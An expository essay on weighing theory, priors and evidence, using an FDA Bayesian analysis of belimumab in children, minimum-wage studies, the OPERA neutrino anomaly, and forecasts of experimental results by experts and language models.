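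A real prior has a source that other people can trace. The adult part of the belimumab prior came from two randomised trials, and anyone can check the number of responders in each. Someone who made up a Beta(30, 70) prior could not identify the hundred patients it represents. It also matters which results are left out. *Drug Development in Pediatric Systemic Lupus Erythematosus (Childhood-Onset SLE)* (Gotschlich, 2026), a talk by an FDA doctor, lists an earlier adult trial of the infusion that was not part of the prior. There were reasons to leave it out, since it had different main outcomes and admitted patients with only a history of the antibodies typical of lupus. But a company that could drop trials without saying so could get almost any prior it wanted from real patients' results.

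Even a traceable prior is useless if the old cases are a poor guide to the new ones, which was Norton's point about bismuth and wax. The FDA had good reasons to think the adult data were relevant. The trials had similar entry criteria and the same main outcome, and the same dose by body weight led to nearly the same average concentration in the blood just before an infusion, 56.2 micrograms per millilitre in children and 55.6 in adults. But Brunner and colleagues note that lupus that starts in childhood is more active, affects the kidneys and nervous system more often, and does damage faster. They excluded children with acute severe kidney disease or active disease of the central nervous system, so the trial provides little evidence about some of the cases in which children may differ most from adults.

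Only 13 of the 93 patients were under 12, and three of those received the placebo, so the evidence for a six-year-old comes mostly from teenagers and adults. In July 2026 Gotschlich still listed the differences between adult and childhood lupus as an uncertainty for a workshop to address. By then the FDA had extended results from other patients to approve four drugs for one form of childhood arthritis and eleven for another. Earlier programmes for childhood lupus, however, had needed studies of whether the drug worked in children.

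Nobody should count the same observations twice. If the doctor revises Beta(30, 70) to Beta(42, 78) after the trial and then mistakenly adds the trial again, the estimate rises from 35% to 39% and the effective sample size from 120 to 140, although there are no new patients. The mistake is harder to spot when the observations have also influenced a judgement. One of the FDA's reasons for thinking it appropriate to use the adult data is that the children's and adults' results agree. But that agreement already raises the weight on the adult part of the mixture after the trial. If it also helped persuade reviewers that 55% was a reasonable starting weight, it was counted twice. Nobody can rule this out, because the FDA requested the analysis after the trial had ended. Pooling the 97.5% result with the two adult trials would also count the adults twice.

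### What the FDA asks of people who use priors

The FDA published its recommendations on Bayesian methods in January 2026 and invited comments for 60 days. They are still a draft and will not be binding even when final. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, the statistician Ji (2026) warns companies against reading the recommendations merely as permission to use Bayesian methods, since the agency also expects a justification for each design.

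A company that wants to use earlier results should explain why it needs them and why they are relevant. Under the draft, it should review all the relevant evidence, including any that suggests the drug might not work, and describe every source it used or excluded, with reasons. It should choose the prior before the trial, and preferably decide how to collect and combine the sources before searching for them. In some cases, the FDA suggests settling the method of borrowing before the company knows the results of the trials it will borrow from. These rules address quite directly whether the old cases are traceable and similar to the new one. Their main protection against double counting is the requirement to choose the prior in advance, which the belimumab analysis did not meet. In its own case study, the FDA now tells companies to plan such analyses before they see the data.

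Companies should also report how much influence the prior has, for example by giving its effective sample size, and repeat the analysis with other reasonable priors. They should work out in advance what will happen if the new results clash with the prior. In the doctor's case, if the hundred earlier patients were a good guide, 12 or more successes in 20 would occur only about once in a hundred trials, which is a reason to suspect that the new patients are different. (George Box recommended similar checks of statistical models against data.)

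### Opinion in the prior

Critics of Bayesian methods object that priors let opinion into what should be a report of the data. The belimumab analysis gives them some support. The adult results were measurements, but the 55% was a judgement, and so was the decision to make the sceptical part of the prior vague rather than concentrated near zero. The FDA's draft allows expert opinion as a source for a prior, and suggests formal interviews with experts as one way to decide how much to discount old results. A company selling a drug has an obvious interest in judgements that favour it.

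The critics can also point to the risk of false positives. If the FDA had fixed the 55% weight beforehand and belimumab did nothing for children, about 18% of trials of this size would still pass by chance, with results at least as favourable as the actual one. Conventional trials keep that risk to 2.5%.

Defenders of priors reply that leaving out past results is also a choice, and often a worse one. Ignoring the adult trials means treating the results of 1,125 patients with the same disease, half of them on the same dose of the same drug, as irrelevant to children. The flat prior isn't neutral either, because under Beta(1, 1) a success rate above 90% is as likely as one between 30% and 40%, which hardly any doctor would believe of a treatment for a stubborn disease. Ordinary trials also rely on judgements of similarity, since researchers who analyse all their patients together assume that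 each is equally relevant to the result. And even if reviewers had not formally used the adult trials, they would still have known about them when they decided. Writing down the weight lets a reader who thinks 55% is too generous try another figure. At 25%, the rough calculation above gives a probability of about 93%.

The FDA advises against using the rate of false alarms to measure how much a prior contributes. It argues that a prior representing good evidence of a benefit should not be assessed by assuming there is no benefit. In such cases it is more interested in how many of the drugs that pass really work, which depends on how often drugs that work in adults fail in children. If 100 drugs that work in adults were each tested in a children's trial like this one, and 10 did nothing for children while the rest worked as well as in adults, about 3% of the drugs that passed would be useless.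 If 50 did nothing, about 23% would be. The critics are right that the weight on the adult data was partly opinion, but researchers could check it against a count of how often past drugs that worked in adults failed in children. The FDA's reviewers chose to rely on a clinical assessment of how similar the child and adult patients were.

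## The minimum wage, where theory and measurement disagreed

A well-established theory can also act as a prior. One such theory predicts that minimum wages reduce employment, and economists have argued for more than thirty years about how much weight to give it when measurements suggest otherwise. In *Be less trusting of intuitive arguments about social phenomena*, the sceptic from the evaporative cooling exchange used this as the main example of a convincing argument that data had overturned. The argument was supported by a successful theory and by regressions linking minimum wages to unemployment, and the sceptic thought the question was perhaps the most heavily studied in social science.

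One commenter disputed that the data had overturned anything. The commenter agreed that the claim was literally false, since a very low minimum does nothing, but knew of no disproof that mattered in practice, and cited two papers from 2021 that had found job losses. The sceptic answered with a review of studies that found no extra unemployment until the minimum reaches about 60% of the median wage, and with a poll in which most economists did not agree that a $15 minimum would raise unemployment substantially. The commenter replied that several of those economists did expect losses and objected only to the word "substantially". One who had voted "disagree" put the loss at 1.5%, or 780,000 people by the commenter's calculation, so someone who had expected a $15 minimum to reduce employment would feel vindicated.

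By the end, the sceptic was defending the narrower claim that a *low* minimum wage has no effect on employment. The commenter was mostly talking about a high one, so both could have been right.

### One employer or many

The textbook argument goes like this:

1. Each extra worker adds less to an employer's revenue than the one before.
2. Employers hire another worker only if that worker adds at least as much to revenue as to costs.
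3. An extra worker adds exactly one wage to costs.
4. So employers hire until the last worker brings in just enough to cover the wage.
5. If the law raises the wage, the last few workers no longer bring in enough to cover it.
6. So employers hire fewer people.

Step 3 is true of an employer that competes with many others and can hire as many people as it likes at the going wage, but not of one big enough to affect the wage, which economists call a monopsonist. To attract one more worker, a monopsonist has to offer a higher wage and then pay that wage to everybody else as well.

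A small example shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose that when a town has L workers, the last one hired adds 20 − L dollars an hour to revenue, and that employers must offer 2 + L dollars an hour to attract L workers. Competing employers bid up the wage until 20 − L equals 2 + L, which gives 9 workers at $11 an hour.

A single employer stops hiring sooner. Six workers at a wage of 8 cost 48 an hour. A seventh would want 9, and paying everyone 9 would bring the bill to 63. The seventh worker would therefore add 15 to the bill and bring in only 13, so the employer hires six.

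If the law sets a minimum of 10, the employer can no longer save money by keeping the workforce small and the wage low. Eight people are willing to work for 10, and the eighth brings in 12, so the employer hires all eight. With a minimum of 15, only the first five workers bring in enough to cover their pay, so employment falls to five.

| Minimum wage | Workers hired by competing employers | Workers hired by a single employer |
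|---|---|---|
| None | 9, at a wage of 11 | 6, at a wage of 8 |
| 10 | 9, still at 11 | 8 |
| 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 14 | 6 | 6 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 |

If employers compete and the minimum is above the going wage, the argument is valid, and we can check that without a survey. Whether fast-food restaurants are more like the competing employers or the single one is a question of fact. Many employers are probably in between, because workers don't hear about every vacancy and can't travel to every job. The economist George Stigler, an opponent of minimum wages, had already allowed for the exception in 1946, so it wasn't invented to explain away awkward data.

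Even the single employer cuts jobs if the minimum is high enough, and at 20 it would hire nobody. So whether a minimum wage reduces employment depends on how high it is, and a study of one increase may be a poor guide to the effects of a much larger one.

### Restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania

On 1 April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept its at $4.25. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants by telephone, 331 of them in New Jersey and the rest in eastern Pennsylvania. They asked about staff, wages and prices shortly before the increase and again about eight months after. An interviewer then visited the 39 restaurants that had not responded to the second round of calls and found that six had closed permanently. Card and Krueger counted those six as having no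 employees.

With each part-timer counted as half a worker, the average New Jersey restaurant went from 20.4 workers to 21.0, while the average Pennsylvania restaurant went from 23.3 to 21.2. Employment in New Jersey therefore rose by 2.76 workers per restaurant relative to Pennsylvania, or 13%. Based on earlier research, Card and Krueger took the standard theory to predict a loss of 0.4 to 1.0 workers per restaurant.

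About three quarters of that relative gain comes from the decline in Pennsylvania. Crediting it to the minimum wage requires arguing that New Jersey restaurants would also have lost workers if the law had not changed. Card and Krueger had a good argument for this. The region was in a slump, and New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5 or more, which the law hardly affected, lost almost as many workers on average as those in Pennsylvania. But no one could record how many workers New Jersey restaurants would have had without the law.

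The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from roughly 0.1 to 5.4 workers, so it only just excludes zero. In some versions of the analysis, Card and Krueger could not rule out a small loss. The results also did not fit the single-employer model well. Under that model, an employer that hires more people should sell more and charge less, but meal prices rose in New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania, by slightly more than enough to cover the higher wages. Some restaurants had been paying bonuses to staff who found new recruits, probably because they had trouble hiring at their chosen wage. These restaurants did not grow faster than the others.

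Neumark and Wascher (2000), in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*, checked the finding against payroll records from 230 restaurants in the same chains and states. They found that employment in New Jersey had fallen by 4.6% relative to Pennsylvania, or a little under one worker per restaurant. This was within the range the standard theory had predicted. Changes in employment also varied three times as much in the telephone data as in the payroll data, which suggests that many managers had given rough answers. Random errors of this kind would not favour either state, but they make a large difference more likely to arise by chance.

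The payroll records also had problems. According to CEPR (1996), a left-leaning think tank, Neumark and Wascher received an early batch from 71 restaurants through the Employment Policies Institute, whose director was a lobbyist for restaurant companies. In *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase*, Card and Krueger (1998) found that trends in the payroll sample differed sharply depending on whether firms reported weekly, fortnightly or monthly, possibly for seasonal reasons. Once they allowed for this, they found that hours of work had grown equally in the two states.

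They also obtained government records covering nearly all the fast-food restaurants in the area, which showed similar or slightly faster growth in New Jersey. In their published reply, quoted in CEPR's *Krueger and the Minimum Wage*, they concluded that the increase had little or no effect on employment. This was a weaker claim than the 13% gain, but there was still no sign of the expected losses.

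### California's $20 fast-food wage

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage from $16 to $20 for workers at fast-food chains with at least 60 locations nationwide. This was a much larger increase in dollars, and researchers had far better data than a telephone survey, but they still reached conflicting conclusions.

*Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) uses two government data sets: the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which counts people on employers' payrolls, and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which also record people joining and leaving firms. In the revised version, fast-food employment after one year was 3% lower than it would otherwise have been according to the census, and 1.5% lower according to the indicators. After two years, it was about 3.5% lower in both.

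Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, used the same two sources and found little or no job loss. He reported an own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1% rise in pay. In the census data, a simple comparison with other states gave an elasticity of −0.19, or a loss of about 1.3% for the 7% pay rise he estimated. When he gave more weight to the states whose fast-food employment had moved most like California's before the law, the elasticity shrank to −0.04, or a loss of about 0.3%.

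Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of comparison group. The Cato Institute's *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?* summarises an earlier version of the Clemens study, which gives three estimates from the same census. Fast-food employment in California fell by 2.7% relative to the rest of the country. But it had been growing slightly faster than elsewhere before the law, and assuming that trend would have continued, the loss was 3.2%. The estimated loss is 3.6% after adjusting instead for how California's other industries performed relative to the same industries elsewhere.

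Dube's method avoids some of these assumptions. Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues (2023), who use a similar method in *Minimum wage effects and monopsony explanations*, point out that a reweighted comparison does not require all the states to have been on parallel paths. It does require that the match would have lasted without the law. According to Altiorem's *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*, a summary of Dube's paper, Idaho makes up 61% of his reweighted comparison and Utah another 22%. Idaho's fast-food employment may have tracked California's for years, but it would not necessarily have continued to do so through 2025.

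The data sets also count different things. The census includes everyone paid during one pay period each month. If someone quits during that period and a replacement starts, the census counts two people for one job. Dube found that far fewer workers left their jobs after the increase, which would lower the count even if restaurants had the same number of positions.

This effect is probably too small to explain the whole difference. According to the summary, the share of workers leaving each quarter fell by 3 to 6 percentage points. With fortnightly pay periods, that would lower the count by only about 0.5% to 0.9%, even if restaurants replaced every leaver at once. The effect also cannot easily explain why Clemens and colleagues found the same loss in both data sets after two years. Dube's data from the second source stopped at the end of 2024, nine months after the increase.

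Later data also reflect other events, however. Rogelberg (2026), in *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20*, describes a study by Michael Reich of Berkeley that found no job losses, and reports his warning that later figures would be harder to interpret. Researchers at another Californian university had found that private-sector employment in the state dropped 3.1% after the federal government stepped up immigration raids. Anyone comparing California with other states could mistake part of that drop for an effect of the minimum wage.

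Reich used different data again, including job postings, payroll software and the locations of workers' mobile phones. He estimated that pay rose 11% and prices 1.5%. If labour makes up about 30% of a restaurant's costs, an 11% pay rise adds about 3% to costs. Reich thinks restaurants passed on half of that, which is consistent with the price rise. He dismissed a study that had found cuts in hours and benefits because it relied on interviews with managers and owners and lacked quantitative evidence. He was using "evidence" in the narrow sense. Managers have a reason to complain about the law, but they also know whether they cut anyone's hours, which a count of workers cannot show.

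The estimates are closer than the argument over them suggests. Even if employment fell by 3.5%, a pay rise of 7% or more means that fast-food workers as a group earned more than before, provided their hours did not fall much. The people who lost their jobs or never got one would still be worse off.

### Jobs or jobs per resident

Studies of many increases at once should depend less on what happened in any one state. In *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, Dube (2026) compared the 30 states that had raised their minimum since 2013 with the 20 that had stayed at the federal $7.25. By 2023–2025, restaurant pay had grown 7.7% more in the first group, and restaurant jobs per resident had grown 0.3% more. The jobs figure has a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, so the increases could have reduced restaurant jobs per resident by 3%, but probably not by much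 more.

Measuring employment per resident can hide job losses. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, re-examined an influential study, co-authored by Dube, of 138 minimum wage increases, using the same method and nearly the same data. The original study divided employment by each state's current population and found no overall loss. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez divided by a fixed population and found significant losses, because population tended to fall after a minimum wage increase. If a state with 1,000 residents and 600 jobs loses 3% of both, it has 18 fewer jobs but still 60 jobs for every 100 residents.

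Which calculation is right depends on why the population fell. If people left because a higher minimum wage made work harder to find, dividing by current population hides the damage. If they left because of high rents, and restaurants closed for lack of customers, using a fixed population counts the housing market's effects as effects of the minimum wage. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* also asks whether large numbers of people would really move away because the minimum wage went up. That seems doubtful, but the employment figures alone cannot settle it. Both sides have the same numbers and disagree about what caused them, so a reader has to judge their arguments much as if there were no data.

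### When a theory may outweigh a measurement

James Buchanan, a Nobel laureate in economics, thought the theory should prevail. In an April 1996 letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2013), he wrote that no physicist would claim that "water runs uphill", and no self-respecting economist would claim that raising the minimum wage increases employment. He thought that anyone who seriously claimed this was denying that economics had even minimal scientific content. He was glad that only a handful of economists had abandoned "the teaching of two centuries". The economist Angus Deaton remarked drily that it would be hard to find a better argument for discarding evidence in favour of "science".

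Buchanan gave a reason in an essay from the same year, which Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013) quotes. He argued that the prediction could fail only if employers deliberately made themselves worse off, either before the wage went up or afterwards. This is false of the single employer in the example above. At a wage of 8, six workers bring in 99 an hour and cost 48, leaving 51, and no other number would leave more. With a minimum of 10, the employer does best by hiring eight, who bring in 124 and cost 80, leaving 44. The employer makes as much money as possible both times and still hires more people after the increase. Buchanan's argument works only if employers compete for workers, which was the premise in dispute.

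His position would have been easier to defend if he had only refused to be convinced by one survey. Even if the minimum wage had made no difference in New Jersey, chance would have produced a gap as large as Card and Krueger's, in either direction, about one time in 24. Economists have also often seen people buy less of things that become more expensive. And the 13% gain did shrink to roughly nothing when better data came in.

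In September 2011, physicists faced a much stronger measurement than the New Jersey study's, and they were right not to believe it. OPERA, a detector under a mountain in central Italy, had been recording neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva, about 730 kilometres away. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, and these seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. That would have made them faster than light by about one part in 40,000, which relativity does not allow. The gap was about six times the estimated uncertainty, compared with about twice in the New Jersey study, so it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

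But that calculation covered only the sources of error the team knew about. Suppose a physicist thought there was one chance in a million that neutrinos outrun light by this much, and one in a thousand that the timing equipment had an unnoticed fault of this size. Either would produce the same result, so the physicist should still think a fault is about a thousand times more likely after seeing it. These figures are invented, but most physicists reasoned along these lines.

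They had good grounds for the low prior. Particle accelerators test relativity every day, and one earlier observation concerned neutrinos themselves. In 1987 neutrinos from an exploding star some 168,000 light years away reached the Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years early. (Those neutrinos had much less energy, so a determined defender of the result could suppose that only energetic ones outrun light.)

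The OPERA team had asked other physicists to help look for a mistake. Early in 2012 it reported that a loose fibre-optic cable had delayed a timing signal and made the neutrinos appear early. It also found a smaller clock fault that made them appear late. ICARUS, another detector in the same laboratory, measured a speed consistent with that of light, and so did OPERA once the team had corrected the faults.

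Buchanan had much weaker grounds for confidence. Nobody had measured the effect of minimum wages on employment nearly as precisely as physicists had tested relativity, and the existing measurements conflicted. Card and Krueger note that studies of national teenage employment in the 1970s had usually found job losses, while older comparisons of individual workplaces often had not. The economic prediction also depends on a premise about employers that may hold in some towns but not others, whereas relativity sets the same speed limit for every particle.

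The calculation that made a fault the likelier explanation at OPERA gives a different answer here. Suppose an economist in 1994 gave one chance in five that the premise failed for fast food, and one in five that a telephone survey would mislead this badly if the premise held. Suppose also that the survey was certain to give this result if the premise failed. The odds after the survey are then 0.2 to 0.8 × 0.2, or 5 to 4, that the premise failed. An economist more confident in the premise could reasonably still believe it, but would need some evidence about how restaurants hire, which Buchanan did not offer.

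Neumark and Wascher acted more like the physicists. They suspected a measurement error and checked payroll records for it. They found that the telephone data were noisy. But nobody could repeat the events of 1992 in New Jersey's restaurants with better instruments, as OPERA could repeat its neutrino experiment, and no later study has found an error that both sides accept as the explanation.

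## Experts' predictions of which gym programmes would work

Economists on both sides of the minimum wage dispute mostly explained results they had already seen. Researchers can test how well people judge an idea without data by asking them to write down their predictions before they see the result. Many of the forecasts collected this way are about experiments meant to change people's behaviour.

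One of the largest such experiments took place at 24 Hour Fitness, an American gym chain. Katherine Milkman, Angela Duckworth and colleagues published it in *Nature* in December 2021 and called it a megastudy. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines this as a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at once on the same population, with the same measure of success. *Huge New Study Identifies Dozens of Ways to Boost Exercise* (Kish, 2021) reports that 61,293 gym members took part. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of 53 four-week programmes or to a control group, which received a small payment and no advice. In the basic programme, people planned when to exercise, got text reminders and earned about 22 cents per visit. Other programmes added to or varied this, for example with quizzes about how many Americans exercise.

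The programmes had modest effects. *Megastudy scepticism* (Collins, 2022) reports that the control group went to the gym 1.48 times a week and that 24 of the 53 programmes (45%) produced a statistically significant increase, ranging from 9% to 27%, or 0.14 to 0.40 visits a week. The best programme paid people about nine cents extra for coming back after they missed a planned workout. Few programmes did clearly better than the basic one. According to a Nature Asia press release, only 8% led to a measurable change after the four-week programmes ended. Duckworth and Milkman warn that the top programme in a megastudy has probably been lucky, so its true effect is likely to be smaller than measured.

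Milkman's team also asked behavioural practitioners, public health academics and lay people to predict the effects. Shaywitz (2022), in *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don't Fall Into The Cynicism Trap*, quotes the findings that there were "no robust correlations" between predicted and actual effects and that the predictions were "9.1 times too optimistic". Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, looked at the 90 practitioners separately. They expected the average programme to add 2.5 visits a week, but it added about one visit every six weeks. They overestimated the effects of all 53 programmes. Predicting no effect for every programme would have given an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 6.02 for the practitioners.

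An estimate of 2.5 visits would be about 15 times too high, which does not fit well with the figure of 9.1. Perhaps some judges gave the total number of visits rather than the increase. Subtracting the control group's 1.48 visits would then leave about one extra visit a week, which is still six times too high.

The experts' failure to rank the programmes is weaker evidence against their judgement than it seems. Collins points out that each judge rated only three programmes, and that each programme got about 31 forecasts, only five of them from practitioners. The measured order was also unreliable, because each programme had only about a thousand members. Based on Collins's figures for the study's precision, chance alone would have produced an estimated gap of about 0.3 visits a week between the best and worst of 53 equally good programmes. The actual gap was 0.43. Some results were also hard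 to predict, since a programme that told people exercise was common and becoming more so came third, while one that told them only that it was common came last.

These problems do not explain the errors in size. Bowen found the same optimism elsewhere. In this table, a nudge is a small change, such as a reminder or a reworded letter, meant to influence people without forcing them.

| What the forecasters predicted | Forecasters | Average forecast | Average result |
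|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits a week | 90 practitioners | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people after a text message | 24 academics | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Effect of nudges in 126 trials, in percentage points | 237 behavioural scientists | 4.98 | 1.61 |
| Share of published psychology findings that a repeat study would confirm | 76 psychologists | 54% | 32% |

For the first three rows, a prediction of no effect would have been more accurate than the typical expert's prediction. Bowen suggests that judges think about the message in front of them and forget the work schedules, weather and changes of mood that also affect whether somebody goes to the gym. Experience may help a little. Scientists who had run more than five nudge trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 percentage points, less than novices did, but the difference could be due to chance.

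### When averaging helps

Academics did much better in *Predicting Experimental Results*, by DellaVigna and Pope (2018). Nearly 10,000 online workers had ten minutes to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately as often as they could, earning a point for each pair. The task had 18 versions, with about 550 workers in each. Some versions offered money, and others used comparisons with other workers or donations to charity. The researchers showed 208 academics the average scores for three versions (no bonus, one cent per 100 points and ten cents per 100 points) and asked them to predict the other 15.

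The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. It was off by 94 points per version, or about 5% of the average score. Individual academics were off by 169 points on average, and 96% of them did worse than the average forecast. Averaging five forecasts reduced the error to 114 points, and averaging twenty reduced it to 99.

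To see why averaging works, suppose three judges predict the effects of two gym programmes, each of which actually adds 10 visits a year.

| Judge | Forecast for programme 1 | Forecast for programme 2 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 17 | 6.5 |
| Bob | 10 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Cleo | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| Average of the three | 11 | 11 | 1 |

Bob is exactly right about the first programme, but over both programmes the average beats everyone, because high guesses cancel low ones. There is an exact formula for this:

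squared error of the average = average squared error of the judges − variance of their forecasts

For programme 1, the judges' squared errors are 36, 0 and 81, which average 39. The variance of their forecasts (the average squared distance from the forecasts' own mean) is 38, which is 1 less than the average squared error.

If all three judges were too optimistic and every forecast were 10 visits higher, the variance would stay the same, but the average forecast would be 21 for both programmes, so its error would be 11. The judges' own errors would also average 11, and Bob's, at 6.5, would be smaller than the group's. Averaging removes errors that differ from judge to judge but leaves the errors they share. The gym judges shared a large error, so asking more of them would not have made their average forecast of the size of the effects much more accurate.

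DellaVigna and Pope protected their forecasters against a shared error of this kind by showing them three results, including the scores for no bonus and for ten cents, from which they could tell roughly how far effort could rise. The academics were therefore not judging entirely without data. Bowen found that a straight line drawn between the three known results, assuming that workers care only about money, predicted the other versions at least as well as the individual economists did. For example, the economists expected a two-week delay in payment to lower scores by 71 points, but it lowered them by 25.

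The tasks differed in other ways too. Every academic rated all 15 versions, which makes them easier to rank, and outside events are less likely to affect ten minutes of pressing keys than four weeks of ordinary life. Some of the versions also paid very different amounts, whereas many gym programmes were variations on one package.

A later megastudy of 22 text messages about flu vaccination supports the idea that the design of the gym forecasts was partly at fault. Collins reports that lay people who predicted the vaccination rate for every message did quite well. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.6 with the results, and they got the average increase about right, though they missed the best message. The forecasts of the scientists who had designed the messages did not correlate with the results at all. (Collins also says that these scientists underestimated the increase by about a quarter,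 which conflicts with the 4.5 in Bowen's data. A few extreme guesses may have pulled that average up.)

The gym and key-pressing studies are only two cases, and people tend to cite whichever supports their view. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects posted on a website for such forecasts between 2020 and 2024, 66 of which had results. The average forecast predicted fairly well which effects would be larger, but forecasters generally overestimated the size of effects. Expertise in the relevant field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. So if a plausible argument is all a reader has to judge a new programme by, the direction of the predicted effect deserves more trust than its size.

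### Forecasts by language models

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, provide another way to study what people can know before an experiment. These models are trained on an enormous amount of text. If a model correctly predicts experimental results that were not in that text, then past writing and the description of the experiment together already contained some information about the answer.

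Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4, then a leading model, could predict the results of 70 American survey experiments. In these experiments, researchers typically show different messages to different groups and compare their answers. The team had GPT-4 simulate how people of various backgrounds would answer after each message, and calculated the predicted effects from those answers. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters. In the version published in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), the model was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. For 606 effects from 15 megastudies, the correlations were lower, but again about as high as those of pooled experts.

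Like the gym judges, GPT-4 overestimated the effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. A correlation doesn't reveal this, because doubling every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged. Bickley also notes that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, as one would expect if their errors differ.

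Other tests of GPT-4 found weaknesses. *The AI interviewer*, which reviews this research, describes an attempt to reproduce 154 psychology experiments with simulated participants. The model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test on 319 published field experiments in which GPT-4 picked the right outcome about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies about gender or set outside the West.

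A model may have already read the results of published experiments. Ashokkumar's team therefore looked separately at experiments that had not been published or posted before the model's training data ended, and the correlations stayed high. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models without internet access the plans that researchers had registered before their experiments, and asked for numerical forecasts. Her main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers, all first released in 2026.

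Vivalt screened for leaked results in three stages. She kept only papers that came out after the models' cut-off dates. She then searched for earlier disclosures of their results in places such as conference talks, abstracts and news reports, and excluded a paper if she found any. Finally, she had the models list any results they recalled. They listed none for the papers that had passed the first two stages but some for papers she had already excluded, so this check could catch at least some leaks. She also removed the papers that each model had forecast best, since leaked results would probably be among them. Even with up to half of the papers removed, the models did better on the rest than a simple benchmark. These checks can't rule out leaks completely, but leaks are unlikely to explain most of the accuracy.

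The newest model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested only on the 862 effects from papers released since May. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result. (The standard deviation measures how much people differ on an outcome. If it were 15 points on an exam, 0.053 would be less than one point.) Most of the effects were small, so a forecast of zero would often have been close too. Always guessing the average effect in the other papers gave an average squared error of 0.035, and always guessing zero gave 0.040. The model's error was 0.021, just over half the error from guessing zero. In Bowen's three studies of nudges, the experts had done worse than always guessing zero.

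The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models they contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. The oldest model's ranges were too narrow and contained the result 65% of the time.

Vivalt did not ask human experts to forecast the same effects, so her results do not show that the models are better than people at forecasting them. Only about a tenth of the questions she drew from the plans remained after matching and screening, and well-described studies may be the easiest to predict. The models also had information from the plans, a few of which included results from pilot studies, though accuracy was similar without those papers.

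Even so, these forecasts count against the strictest position on arguments without data. Nobody had measured these effects when the researchers wrote their plans, yet what was already on record narrowed down the answers considerably. Vivalt asks what people gain from research whose results only modestly change what a forecaster expected, and suggests more ambitious projects and more work on questions where the models are unsure. But a forecast differs from an argument in how readers can judge it. They can examine the warrant in Spock's advice about babies and see that it is weak, but they can judge a bare number from a model or an expert only by the forecaster's record.

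### Past cases or a theory of the case

Often there is no trial and no forecaster with a good record. One can then look at how similar cases turned out, which psychologists call the outside view, or predict the result from the details of the case, which they call the inside view.

A study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (2002) is a standard argument for the outside view. They asked some people to describe in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, these people expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while others who were asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so describing the details made people more optimistic but no faster. Similarly, students who expected to finish an assignment ten days early finished one day early. When asked, they said they usually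 finished such work one day before the deadline, but they had not used this experience in their predictions.

In related research for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades. He borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, and foxes, who combine many smaller observations. The hedgehogs were substantially less accurate than the foxes. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did at least as well as the experts.

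Yudkowsky, whose essay on evaporative cooling started the forum dispute, thinks people take this lesson too far. In *Blind Empiricism* (2017) he accepts that the outside view works for Christmas shopping, where each year is much like the last. In a new situation there may be no close comparison, or several that suggest different predictions, and people who disagree can each insist on the one that suits them. His example is a founder who expected his company to grow no larger than the average firm in a related industry, although his product had a different use and little direct competition. Yudkowsky wanted him to work out who would benefit from the product and what stood in the way of selling it to them, but the founder thought this was too much like fantasy.

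The gym study shows that choosing a comparison can be hard even when there are plenty of past cases. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who assembled the 126 nudge trials in Bowen's table, found that nudges reported in academic journals had raised the share of people who did what was wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In the trials they collected from two large organisations that test nudges for governments, the effect was a fraction of that. Someone who used the journal results as the comparison would have been following the outside view but still expected far too much. One needs a theory about why the journals' figures are higher, for instance that journals seldom print failures, to see that the second set was the better guide.

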